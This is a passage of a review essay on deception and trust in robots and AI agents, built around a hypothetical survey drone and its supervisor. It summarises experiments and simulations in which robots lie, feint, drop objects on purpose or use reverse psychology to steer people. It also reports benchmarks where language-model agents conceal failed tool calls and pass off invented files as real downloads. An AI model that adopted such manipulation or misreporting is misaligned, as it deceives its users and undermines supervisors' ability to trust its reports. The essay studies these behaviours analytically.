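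An excuse may restore the most trust when it blames neither the robot's ability nor its integrity. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions while navigating. Trust recovered best when the robot blamed outside circumstances and worst when it blamed its own integrity. If the coastline drone's software chose its messages by how much trust they restored, it would therefore learn to blame the wind for a skipped stretch whether or not there had been any wind.

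Restoring trust is not always the right aim. Kox and colleagues point out that lower trust can be a sensible response to learning a partner's priorities. By the usual measure the robot's explanation failed, because the scout's belief in its benevolence fell, but it left her better informed. She now knew that the robot would risk her safety to save time. The researchers suggest that robots should state such priorities before a mission, and expect that trust would then fall less when something goes wrong.

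### From games to supervised work

None of these participants has the same job as the coastline supervisor. A banker in Checkmate can watch but can't take over. The scout in the military simulation follows the robot's lead, and the players in the firefighting game can call the robot but can't make it come. Xu's drone obeys every command, so the refusal central to the firefighting game could not happen in his team. The closest match to the supervisor's job is in the search game with red and pink targets, where the person doesn't see the work and has to decide whether to accept the result.

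The participants were also unlike professional supervisors. Kox and colleagues note that soldiers might understand a robot's decision to put the mission first and judge it less harshly. A professional survey drone pilot might likewise be slower than a student to interpret a dropped connection as unwillingness, because she has seen many.

However, people may distinguish bad faith from error better at work than in these experiments, provided they see enough of the robot's failures to notice a pattern. A military mission took about 12 minutes, the firefighting game about 20, and Checkmate had only five rounds, in two of which the runner misbehaved. A supervisor who uses the same drone for months sees its failures accumulate. If the gaps in its log always fall where flying uses the most battery, she has evidence of a motive that no participant in a short game could have collected.

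Webb and Hunt argue that in dangerous work the aim should be trust that is good enough for the next task, which they call satisficing trust. They count integrity as a component of trust, along with capability and predictability. When trust is too low, the robot can try to rebuild it, or people can take more control so that they need less trust. In one of their examples, an unreliable drone is flying near civilians, and the team's plan would require a person to take over some of the drone's decisions.

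Taking control is a good answer to doubts about performance. If the coastline supervisor thinks her drone will lose the shore in high surf, she can steer it herself. Taking control helps less if she suspects that the drone skips stretches and hides the omissions. She can be sure of the coast she covers while steering, but she still has to decide whether to believe the log for the kilometres the drone flew before she took over.

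## What happens to trust when a robot deceives

The robots in the experiments described so far let people down by failing, refusing or breaking a promise. A robot can also mislead someone about what it is doing, what it can do or what is happening around it. Few researchers have tested this. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, searched two scientific databases up to early 2024 for experiments on how people react when a robot deceives them. They included 16 experiments with 2,663 participants in total, 1,565 of them in a single experiment. The review covered only deception that researchers had deliberately programmed, so the experiments show how people respond to a deceptive robot but not whether a robot would start deceiving people by itself.

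### Feints with an ice cream cone

Turkish ice cream sellers tease customers by holding out a cone on a long rod and whisking it away several times before handing it over. For *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, researchers in Korea and Canada built a robot arm that does the same with a cone-shaped object on a 55-centimetre rod. A sensor tracks the person's hand, and the arm dodges it with five tricks, such as swinging the cone away in a large arc just as the hand arrives. This is deception in the sense used here, because the robot makes the person expect the cone in the wrong place and the trick depends on that expectation.

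The researchers recruited 91 people and lost one person's data to an equipment failure. Each participant took the cone from the robot twice, once with feints and once without, in random order. The researchers told them the study was about handovers but did not mention deception. One group got a short version of the routine, another a version twice as long, and a third a version twice as long again. After each handover, participants rated the robot on version 2 of the MDMT and on other scales. The effect sizes below are again partial eta squared, where 0.01 is conventionally small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

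| Rating | With feints | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | lower | 0.50 |
| Competent | higher | 0.06 |
| Ethical | lower | 0.15 |
| Transparent | lower | 0.36 |
| Benevolent | lower | 0.27 |
| Perceived safety | lower | 0.50 |
| Pleasure | higher | 0.45 |

Reliability and competence both belong to performance trust, but here a single act of deception raised the robot's perceived competence and lowered its perceived reliability. Dodging a hand takes skill, but a robot that keeps dodging is hard to predict. The rise in competence is the weakest of these results because it is significant only across all 90 people, not within any of the three groups. Still, it points to a problem with Xu's single question about a robot's performance. Someone who had just chased the cone around would have to decide whether the question was about competence or reliability.

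Reliability also fell more than any moral measure did. A researcher who measured only performance would have noticed that something was wrong, and would probably have concluded that the robot should move more predictably. That would have been the right fix here, because the unpredictable movements were the deception, but a drone can file a false report without flying any differently.

The results also suggest that the MDMT's moral ratings reflect more than how much people like a robot. Participants enjoyed the handover more when the robot feinted, but they rated the robot as less ethical, transparent and benevolent.

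The experiment can't separate the effect of the deception from the effect of the movements. The robot that feinted also took longer and swung a rod around in front of people's hands. A robot that waved the cone about without trying to fool anyone might have seemed unsafe and unreliable too, but the experiment didn't include one. The moral ratings are harder to explain this way, although people might call a robot less considerate because it kept them waiting. The length of the routine doesn't seem to have mattered much, since none of the ratings of the deceptive handover differed significantly between the three groups.

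Other experiments with misleading movements give similar results. Esposito and colleagues report that Ayub and colleagues showed 60 people a robot that disguised which target it was heading for. The participants considered it more intelligent and entertaining than a straightforward robot, but trusted it less.

### A false warning about the police

In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard tested a robot's lie that people had to act on. According to Esposito and colleagues, participants drove through a simulated emergency with a robot assistant that falsely told them there were police on the road. Twenty people took part in person and 341 online.

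In person, 45 percent of participants kept their speed down, compared with 31 percent online. The 45 percent is only nine people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Those nine explained that the robot seemed to know more about the situation than they did. Esposito and colleagues add that without a robot "only 11% exceeded speed limits", but they presumably mean that only 11 percent kept to the limit, since otherwise the warning would have made people drive faster.

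The drivers' explanation suggests how performance trust can make a lie effective. They complied because they thought the robot had better information, and they didn't need any view about its honesty to do so. The coastline supervisor is in a similar position when she reads a report on a stretch that only the drone observed.

After the drive, participants found out that there had been no police. The robot then did one of five things:

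- It gave no apology.
- It apologised without admitting that it had lied.
- It admitted the lie and apologised.
- It did so in emotional terms.
- It did so and explained why it had lied.

Trust fell whatever the robot did, both in person and online. Esposito and colleagues write that the apology without an admission left trust significantly lower than the other responses did, but the researchers' press release reports that this apology repaired trust best. The press release is probably right, because Esposito and colleagues' table of results gives a difference in the *change* in trust, and a lower change could mean a smaller drop.

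If so, the robot regained the most trust by apologizing without saying what for. People who hear only an apology can still assume the robot made a mistake, but a confession rules that out. This would fit the military simulation, in which blaming a weak sensor restored more trust than admitting to a choice. It would also mean that a robot's makers can't treat recovered trust as a sign that the robot handled its deception well, since more honest apologies would restore less trust.

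### Three kinds of deception

Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception: lying about the world, hiding a capacity the robot has, and feigning one it lacks. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, wrote a short story about each kind and showed one story to each of nearly 500 people online.

In the first story, a robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home, and the robot says he will be back soon, although he died about three years ago. In the second, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest called Alex. In the third, a robot works in a shop as part of a research project. While carrying a couch with a colleague, it says it will be "really sore tomorrow", although it can't feel anything. The colleague tells it to stop and gets someone else to carry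 the couch.

| What the robot did | Participants | Number who called it deceptive | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Average approval (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lied to Maria | 169 | 93 | 62 | 23 |
| Filmed Alex | 161 | 117 | 78 | −75 |
| Feigned soreness | 166 | 92 | 60 | −39 |

Participants considered the lie to Maria and the feigned soreness about equally deceptive, yet on average they approved of one and disapproved of the other. So people don't judge an act only by how deceptive they think it is.

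Their justifications suggest that the purpose of the deception matters a great deal. Rosero and colleagues asked everyone how they would justify what the robot had done. For the lie to Maria, 64 people said it prevented harm and 34 said it spared her feelings, while only ten said nothing could justify it. For the filming, 58 people said nothing could justify it, 23 suggested the robot was guarding against crime (the story mentions robberies in the area), and 15 suggested the owner wanted to check the quality of the cleaning. For the feigned soreness, 44 said the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues, and 38 said it had no justification. The question practically asked people to invent an excuse, so the refusals are better evidence of their views than the excuses are.

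Most people who read about the robot that feigned soreness called it deceptive, although Danaher thinks feigned feelings usually aren't deception. The result is only weak evidence against his view, because the story told readers outright that the robot had no feelings, whereas Danaher is considering people who can judge only from its behaviour.

### Who else was deceptive

Rosero and colleagues also asked whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive. This is close to asking whether people agree with Ryan that any bad faith lies with the humans behind a machine.

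Most participants who read about the secret filming thought someone besides the robot was deceptive. Of the 161, 111 named the owner or manager of the house and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator, while 32 named nobody else. But 132 of the 169 who read about Maria and 123 of the 166 who read about the sore robot named nobody else. Even among those who mentioned programming in the story about the sore robot, 62 percent didn't consider anyone else deceptive.

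One explanation is that people look for a human deceiver when they can see what a human would gain from the deception. A landlord might want to watch his guests, but it is less obvious what a programmer would gain from telling Maria that her husband is on his way. The coastline drone would be harder to judge this way. If its software makes false entries because they raise a score, nobody at the company obviously profits, so a supervisor might not think to ask who chose the score.

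Answering this question is also different from assigning blame. A person can think that a programmer was completely open about what he built and still hold him responsible for what it did.

There was only one story for each kind of deception, and the stories differ in other ways. Secret filming also invades a guest's privacy, and much of the disapproval may be about that. A third of participants didn't explicitly name the deception when asked which behaviour they had been judging.

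### Approval and trust

Rosero and colleagues measured approval, not trust, and someone can approve of a robot's lie but trust the robot less afterward. Maria's daughter might be glad that the robot lied to her mother. But the next time it tells her that her mother has eaten well and slept through the night, she might wonder whether it is lying to her out of kindness too.

*Trust in deceptive robots*, by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, suggests that kind lies can increase trust. It cites Levine and Schweitzer, who studied lies between people, but most of the robot experiments it describes found that deception lowered trust. An experiment by Winkle and colleagues offers some support from robots, though it concerns feigned feelings and preferences. Three robots encouraged people to exercise. One said it was pleased to be working with them, another claimed to share their preferences about exercise,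 and the third made no social conversation. People rated the first two as more expert and more trustworthy than the third, and did more repetitions for them. Most considered the first two robots either not deceptive or deceptive in an acceptable way.

The robot in the shop also feigned a feeling when it claimed to be sore, and people disapproved. But its claim got it out of work and left somebody else to carry the couch. Winkle's robots claimed feelings to help the person they were talking to, who could see the benefit in her own exercise.

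Shim and Arkin tested kind deception by having a robot make a happy, surprised gesture to older adults doing a mental and physical exercise, even when the participants kept getting answers wrong. They performed no better than with truthful feedback, though they found the task less demanding.

In his doctoral thesis, *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?*, Rogers (2024) argues that people often do well by lying, so a robot designed to learn social skills from them may come to lie as they do. He is interested in lies that benefit others, but a robot that learned when people lie would also have many selfish examples to learn from.

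### A robot that blames its partner

In the larger review, the closest thing to deception at work is an experiment by Wijnen and colleagues, in which a robot denied its mistake and blamed the person it was working with. Participants then rated it as less trustworthy, less kind and less responsible, but their ratings of its intelligence did not change significantly. They also gave it fewer tokens in a trust game, in which a player hands over tokens and depends on the other player to return some.

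This is one of the few results in which deception changed what people did as well as what they said. In Checkmate, people lent no less to a cheat than to a bad driver. Being blamed for someone else's mistake is personal. The participant also knew that the accusation was false, while a banker in Checkmate could only guess why her payment was small. The study had only 14 participants, so the result needs repeating, and some of the drop may be a reaction to the mistake rather than to the lie about it.

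The same difficulty arose in Alessandra Rossi and Silvia Rossi's study of 37 people, which used a memory card game. Participants whose robot gave wrong suggestions trusted it less and had more doubts about its reliability and capabilities. The wrong suggestions helped neither the robot nor the player, so players had no reason to suspect a motive, and a robot with a poor memory would have looked the same to them.

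### Deception that goes unnoticed

Nearly all of these participants knew about the deception by the time they gave their ratings. They saw the ice cream robot feint, and the drivers learned that there had been no police. Rosero's readers knew about the camera in the rental house, but Alex, the character in the story, does not. If Alex had filled in a questionnaire at the end of the holiday, the answers would presumably have been based on how well the robot cleaned.

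A supervisor in the field is more like Alex than like the readers, since she may never learn that her drone skipped a stretch of coast. Vázquez and colleagues came close to testing this kind of deception with a robot referee in a game of whack-a-mole. The 24 students played in groups, and the robot announced the winner of each round. In its honest mode it named the real winner, and in its other mode it named whichever player had lost most often among those who had responded within half a second.

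Players struggled to tell the two modes apart. Those who went from the honest mode to the dishonest one became more suspicious, but those who went the other way did not become less suspicious. The most suspicious players also tended to agree that the robot was malfunctioning, so they had noticed something but taken it for a fault.

Short and colleagues found the same tendency in games of rock-paper-scissors with 73 students. Sometimes the robot cheated by changing its hand after seeing the other player's, and sometimes it misreported what had been played. Students who saw it change its hand usually described it as wanting to win and planning how to. Those who heard the false announcement more often thought it had made an error or been badly programmed.

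Only the false announcement resembles a survey report. If the coastline supervisor reacts as these students did, she will treat the first false entry she finds as a bug. She will trust the drone's performance less, which counts as a loss of trust under a definition based on performance. But she will ask an engineer to check the logging software, and he may find nothing to fix if the log is producing the entries its scoring rule rewards.

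Repetition should help a supervisor detect deception, but how much it helps depends on how the robot deceives. In experiments by Dragan and colleagues, a robot arm misled people about which of two objects it was reaching for. When it always made an exaggerated move towards the wrong one, people learned the trick after several rounds. When it mixed honest movements with misleading ones, they stayed uncertain. A drone that reported almost every stretch truthfully would be hard to catch for the same reason, and its supervisor could not rely on growing suspicion to know when to check.

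## Does a shared goal remove the motive to deceive?

A supervisor who can't count on catching a deceptive drone could still relax if the drone had nothing to gain by deceiving her. Xu argues that a shared goal has roughly that effect. Similarly, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, assume that people won't expect a robot to deceive them on purpose, because a human and a robot working on the same task share the same measure of success. But in a simulation in the same paper, the robot deliberately drops bottles to change what a person thinks of it.

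### When the truth serves both

Economists have studied the same argument for human advisers. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. When their preferences differ, the sender shares less precise information than it has. For example, a drone programmed to favour slightly more repairs than its supervisor does might report damage to a sea wall only as "light" or "heavy", although it has measured the cracks. Under some further assumptions, the closer the two sides' preferences are, the better the most informative messages possible serve the receiver.

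If the robot and its supervisor have identical preferences, Xu's argument holds for a supervisor who always takes the action she believes is best. If the robot tells her the truth, she takes the action that is best by their shared score, and no lie could lead her to a better one.

Besides a shared goal, the argument requires a supervisor who responds sensibly to what she hears and a message that affects only the decision at hand.

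### A supervisor who does the opposite

Suppose the drone reaches an estuary and its software has to recommend the left or right bank to the supervisor. The correct bank is worth 10 points to both of them and the other is worth nothing. The software has identified the correct bank, but the supervisor distrusts the software and follows its advice only 30 percent of the time.

| What she does the other 70 percent of the time | Points from the truth | Points from a lie |
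|---|---|---|
| The opposite of the advice | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Uses her own judgement, which is right half the time | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 |

The goal is the same in both rows, and only her behaviour differs. If she follows the drone's advice a fraction *f* of the time and otherwise thinks for herself, telling the truth earns 10*f* more points than lying, so it is better unless she always ignores the drone. If she otherwise does the opposite of what the drone advises, the difference is 10(2*f* − 1) points, so lying earns more whenever *f* is below one half.

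The effect on later trust widens the gap. Suppose she finds out afterwards which bank was correct, then faces a second decision of the same kind. Good advice raises the rate at which she follows the drone to 40 percent, and bad advice lowers it to 10 percent. If she thinks for herself when in doubt, telling the truth twice earns 6.5 + 7 = 13.5 points, while lying first and then telling the truth earns 3.5 + 5.5 = 9. If she instead does the opposite of what the drone advises when in doubt, lying twice earns 7 + 9 = 16, while telling the truth first earns at most 3 + 6 = 9. Her distrust then helps the drone, because the surer she is that it's wrong, the more predictably she reverses its advice.

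Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found this pattern in a simulated mission where a person and a robot search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear. Under the researchers' weights for injury and lost time, the team loses 61 points if the person wears the gear and there is a threat, and 50 if there isn't. Without the gear, it loses 110 points if there is a threat and 6 if there isn't. Trust is the share of the person's experience with the robot that has been good, with a wrong recommendation counting twice as much as a right one. A trust level of 0.33 might rise to 0.375 after one right recommendation or fall to 0.29 after one wrong one.

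The robot chooses what to recommend with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for planning when something important is hidden, in this case trust. For each possible recommendation, it estimates the likely result at this site, how that result would change trust, and how the new level of trust would affect results at later sites. It then picks the recommendation with the best expected total result.

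When the program predicted that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it recommended, its best plan was to recommend the action it rated better when trust was above about one half, and the opposite action when trust was below that. Once trust was low, lowering it further improved the program's results. When the program predicted that a distrustful person would use her own judgement, it never manipulated her.

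Guo and colleagues then added a bonus for recommendations that turned out to be right. In the estuary example, any bonus above 4 points would make telling the truth score higher than deceiving. Their bonus starts at about 30 points and shrinks to 0.04 by the last site. It stopped most of the manipulation, except at the end of the mission. The table gives average team scores over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and a starting trust of 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

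| What the distrustful person really does | Robot expects the opposite | The same, with the bonus | Robot expects her own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | −768 | −833 | −878 |
| Uses her own judgement | −809 | −763 | −711 |

Manipulation gains the team 110 points if the program is right about the person and loses 98 if it is wrong. The simulation can't show which is more likely, because it had no human participants. Guo and colleagues cite research on how people deal with each other as evidence that people use reverse psychology at all. A later simulation, *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), produced the same manipulation when the robot's reward depended only on performance.

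The robot deceives the person about its ability, even if she takes its advice to mean the opposite and so ends up with a true belief about the site. She falsely believes that the robot can't tell dangerous sites from safe ones, and the plan depends on her continuing to believe this. If she instead follows the false advice, she may meet a threat without her gear.

### Dropping bottles on purpose

A robot can also gain from distrust when nobody uses reverse psychology. If the person's judgement is better than the robot's, the team does better when she ignores the robot. When Guo and colleagues made the planner treat the person's information about each site as more accurate than the robot's scan, low trust became worth more than high trust.

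Chen and colleagues studied a robot arm that clears three plastic bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. As it reaches for each object, a person can let it continue or step in and take the object herself. If the robot succeeds, the reward is 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If it fails, there is no penalty for a bottle, but the penalty is 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass. Stepping in earns no points.

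Their program, the trust-POMDP, treats trust as a hidden number from 1 to 7 and revises its estimate as the person steps in or holds back. The researchers used data from 222 people online to model how trust changes after each outcome and how trust affects behaviour. The model of behaviour is

b = S(γθ + η)

chance of holding back = S(b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₀)

θ is trust, and b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed with this object. The rewards for success and failure are r₁ and r₀, the researchers fitted γ and η for each object, and S is the function that OPTIMo also uses to turn a number into a probability. For the glass, a person who gives the robot a 50 percent chance of success has a sum of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 9 = −3, and so a 5 percent chance of holding back. At a belief of 90 percent, the chance is 86 percent. For a bottle it never drops below 50 percent, because a failure costs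 nothing.

The program therefore starts with the bottles, where people will let it succeed, and leaves the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a program that ignored trust and took the glass first. They tested both with 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with a real robot. Teams scored higher with the trust-POMDP in both experiments, by 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 in person. People stepped in to save the glass 31 percent less often online and 71 percent less often in person.

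This is strategic communication and not deception. The program chooses the order for its effect on people, but the robot's successes are real, and the belief they encourage, that it can handle a wine glass, is true. (The robot always succeeded in these experiments.)

The deliberate failures happened in a simulation. Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90 percent chance of dropping the glass, cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points, and added the option of failing on purpose. Letting the robot take the glass was now worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, while dropping all three bottles lost only 0.9 points. The robot began with the can, to test the person's trust. If she let the robot take it, her trust was probably high, so the robot dropped the bottles to make her more likely to rescue the glass. If she took the can herself, the robot went on to the glass without dropping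 anything on purpose.

The arm deceives the person watching by dropping bottles on purpose. After seeing it drop several, she will conclude that it can't hold a bottle, and the plan works because she believes this. The deception is in her interest because it protects her glass. But it also relies on the researchers' assumption that she won't expect the robot to deceive her. If she knew that it dropped bottles on purpose, she could infer little about its grip from seeing it drop one.

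A robot that could talk might just warn her about the glass. Chen and colleagues point out that their robot arm can't talk, and that people may ignore warnings anyway. For example, Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but drivers may start to ignore the instruction after thousands of miles without trouble.

The benefit was also small. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the program averaged −1.33 points, compared with −1.67 for one that tried to maximise trust.

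### Lying now to be believed later

A robot that can talk may still have a reason to lie if its reputation matters. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants. On any single decision, she should tell him the truth. But he suspects she might be biased towards one option, and she expects to advise him again.

Suppose some drone makers earn a fee for every flight and tune their software to recommend extra ones. The coastline supervisor doesn't know whether her drone runs such software. It doesn't, and it has found a stretch that needs another flight. If it recommends that flight, it will seem more likely to be biased. In Morris's model this happens even if the advice proves correct, because a biased adviser would have said the same thing.

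A damaged reputation weakens later advice. For example, an adviser's information might be right 90 percent of the time if she is unbiased. If the decision maker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she is unbiased, her recommendation of the suspicious option raises his estimate that it is correct from 50 to 63 percent. If he thinks the chance is 90 percent, it raises the estimate to 83 percent. An unbiased adviser who cares enough about later decisions may therefore advise against an option that she thinks is right. If she cares even more, he expects her to do this and learns nothing from her advice. *Good Lies* (2019) describes a similar temptation for unbiased experts, who may avoid recommending a tax break, even when the recommendation would be sound, in order to show their integrity.

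If the drone says the stretch needs no flight, it is deceiving its supervisor about the coast so that she'll believe it later, even though it shares her goal. This motive disappears if she is certain that the drone is unbiased. Xu told his participants that the robot would never work against them, which would have removed the motive if they believed him. A supervisor in the field who has heard about dishonest makers may doubt that the drone is unbiased, which could give even a well-designed drone a reason to mislead her.

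### Hiding information from someone with the same goal

A robot can also influence a person by controlling what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI assistant that shares a human's goal, although only the human knows exactly what that goal is. Each sees only part of the world. The assistant's action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effects but shown her more.

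They prove that the best assistant sometimes has to interfere. One reason is that hiding something can convey information. If the drone blanks its video only when it senses a storm coming, the supervisor loses the picture but learns about the storm. Another reason is that the assistant can learn what a person wants by watching what she chooses when she knows less. This second reason no longer applies if she can tell the assistant her preferences, or if she already plays optimally.

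The third reason is human error. Suppose the supervisor usually picks the better option but makes more mistakes when two options are close. If she thinks a repeat flight is worth x points, her chance of ordering it is S(x). The flight is really worth either 1 point or 9, with equal probability. If the drone tells her which, she will turn down the 1-point flight 27 percent of the time, and the average gain is 4.87 points. If the drone says nothing, she values the flight at 5 points and almost always orders it, so the drone does slightly better, with an average gain of 4.97 points.

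Emmons and colleagues call this interference instead of deception because it leaves a person who knows the assistant's policy less certain but still able to judge the probabilities correctly. A supervisor who doesn't know the policy, however, could easily take the drone's silence to mean that it has nothing to report. If the plan relies on that mistake, the silence is deception.

Their results also partly support Xu. If the human plays optimally, there is always an equally good solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if some of its actions would count as interference on their own. But that requires the human to understand the assistant's signals perfectly, and a busy supervisor may not.

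### When the goals differ a little

The motive to deceive is easier to explain when the robot's goal differs slightly from the person's. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, imagine a person and a robot setting a table in two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates per round. Both earn a point for every plate on the table, but each loses points for its own effort. The points lost per round equal the square of the number of plates carried, multiplied by 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

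If the person knows how easy carrying is for the robot, it brings all four plates and scores 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 points, while she scores 4. Suppose instead that she doesn't know, and assumes the robot isn't trying to influence her. The robot brings one plate and stops. She concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two herself. The robot now scores 2.8 and she scores 2. This is deception, because the robot gains from her overestimating how hard carrying is for it. A person who allowed for a possible trick, and had good reason to think carrying was easy for the robot, would have let it bring all four.

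Losey and Sadigh also had ten volunteers balance a simulated pole on a moving cart, with a robot's help. In one version the robot always helped. In the other, it first tipped the pole to get people more involved, because its objective rewarded their involvement as well as an upright pole. People did more of the work in the second version, though the pole stayed up for less of the time. They also agreed less that the robot's goal was to keep the pole up (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6), but felt about as sure that they understood its goal. This too is deception, because people were wrong about the part of the goal that was keeping the pole up, and their mistake served the other part, which was getting them involved.

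Another of their simulations is less clear. A robot helping a person push a table first pulls it the wrong way, and the person takes over more of the pushing. Losey and Sadigh say the robot misleads her into thinking it has no interest in the goal. But she had greatly underestimated how strongly the robot avoided effort at first, so the pull may have partly corrected her. The total cost fell for both of them. The pull is deception if it makes her overestimate how strongly the robot avoids effort, rather than only correcting her estimate, which would be strategic communication.

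### Rewards that miss the goal

A robot's makers can share the supervisor's goal while its software doesn't, as when the coastline drone's score counts stretches marked as done. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a 2024 paper on when an AI system should let people switch it off, cites research showing a similar problem with training on human ratings. If raters see only part of the work, the training can lead a system to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

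Rewarding a robot for being trusted can also give it a reason to deceive. Guo and colleagues' bonus is fairly safe because it rewards correct recommendations, and the person learns at each site whether the robot was right. The trust-maximising program that Chen and colleagues simulated had no such check. It went for the glass first, when people were most likely to step in, so they often wouldn't see the robot fail. This protected their trust by hiding a weakness, which is deception if they still think the robot could have managed the glass. A drone rewarded for its supervisor's trust would have a similar reason to hide a skipped stretch.

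Sometimes the designers intend the deception. The roboticists Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin have worked on robots that deceive, and one proposed use is a care robot that misleads its patient for his own good. Losey and Sadigh likewise suggest that robots like theirs could help in rehabilitation, where patients can come to depend on too much assistance. In both cases, the designers decide what is good for the patient, who may disagree. A nurse who supervises the care robot may know about the deception. Xu's assumption would then still hold for her, though not for the patient, but she would be relying on the robot to be honest with her while it misleads him.

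### Whether designers can avoid it

Defenders of the non-deception assumption can reply that designers built each of these robots so that deception would be useful. Guo and colleagues' planner manipulated people only when its designers gave it a model of people that included reverse psychology. Chen and colleagues' robot could fail on purpose only after they added that option. Before that, it reached for the fragile glass first, while people were still wary enough to step in. Xu's drone adjusts to its supervisor's trust only by slowing down when that trust falls.

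Designers can also remedy this by planning for people who use their own judgement, removing deliberate failures from the robot's options, letting people tell the robot what they want, or rewarding it for earning trust honestly. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* gives a way to add such a reward while keeping the loss in task performance within a limit the designer sets.

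This is a good reply for a robot whose designers write out its objective and every action it can take. But it gives up the original argument, because the robot's honesty now comes from these design decisions and not from the shared goal. Xu already treats obedience this way, since he relies on the override switch, not the shared goal, to make the drone obey. Honesty has no such switch, because a drone that writes reports uses the same software for true and false ones.

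Designers also have to notice the problem before they can fix it. Chen and colleagues say that their robot's behaviours "emerge automatically" from the model rather than being programmed by hand. They added deliberate failure as an option, but the program worked out when to use it and on whom. Removing that option is easy for a robot arm that handles five objects, but nobody can list beforehand every false sentence that a talking robot could produce. Emmons and colleagues cite experiments in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people, although the designers had never given them lying as an option.

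## Do current AI systems report honestly to the people they work for?

Xu's drone could follow a coast but could not fabricate a survey. Many of the systems people now supervise run on large language models, which learn to produce text from vast numbers of examples. An agent is such a model connected to tools, such as web search or a file reader. It works through a task in many steps and then reports to the user what it has done. Researchers also use language models to plan a robot's actions and to judge when its task is finished. Nobody writes these systems' reports in advance, and nobody can tell from the code what they will contain, so researchers have to test whether they are honest.

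### Two hundred tasks with something broken

Employees sometimes hide bad news from their managers to look good or avoid punishment. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, looked for the same behaviour in AI agents, whose users give an instruction and see only the final report. The coastline supervisor also has only the final report when she isn't watching the video.

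Their definition of upward deception compares two judgements of the same task:

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(record, goal)

Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the record is everything the agent did. The inequality holds only when the report indicates success and the record shows failure. It does not depend on the agent's reasons, so either a lie or a bug in the coastline drone's log would satisfy it. The rates below are therefore for false or concealing reports, some of which may not be deception in the sense used here.

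Guo, Liu and colleagues wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and arranged for something to go wrong in each one. They never instructed the agent to lie. An agent counted as honest if it mentioned the failure or revealed where its answer really came from. Even an agent that made up a file counted as honest if the file contained some hint that it wasn't real.

| What went wrong | What counted as concealment | Average of 11 models | Lowest | Highest |
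|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Answering without mentioning it | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| The file did not contain the answer | Answering without mentioning it | 76.4% | 55% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (Kimi K2) |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
| There was no download tool | Not mentioning the failed download | 72.0% | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |
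| The file to download did not exist | Not mentioning the failed download | 58.4% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

(The researchers give the last average as 60.7 percent, but their own figures for the 11 models come to 58.4.)

In the two download tasks, agents sometimes wrote the missing file themselves and passed it off as the real one. They did this in 22 percent of cases when there was no download tool and 45 percent when the file didn't exist.

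No model was honest throughout. Llama 3.1 almost never used the wrong file but almost always hid a failed download. GPT-5 always admitted that a file didn't exist, but in 72.5 percent of the tasks without a download tool it didn't mention that the download had failed. Guo, Liu and colleagues think GPT-5 passed off invented files less often because its developer, OpenAI, had trained it against deception. GPT-5 also classified every model's answers, including its own.

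The researchers then changed the instructions for three of the worst models. The table shows the share of reports that concealed something before and after each change.

| Change to the instructions | DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped the required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| Dropped the task that followed the download | 90% → 70% | 90% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60% |
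| Dropped hints about what the file contained | 90% → 90% | 90% → 88.8% | 62.5% → 70% |
| Told the agent not to guess and to report problems | 63.8% → 25% | 83.3% → 50% | 77.5% → 30% |

Guo, Liu and colleagues understate the effect of the last change when they call it limited, since it more than halved the rate for two of the three models. But an agent that conceals a quarter of its failures after its user has told it to report them is still far less honest than Xu's robot, which never deceives.

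Some of these agents were following a badly written instruction that required them to reply with one option from a list and gave them no permitted way to say that they couldn't open the file. But at least about half of the concealment remained when that requirement was removed.

### Newer models with something to gain

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, tested nine newer models and asked when they are most likely to deceive. They wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions each. The neutral version contains only routine requirements. The induced version has the same facts and tools but adds one of four things:

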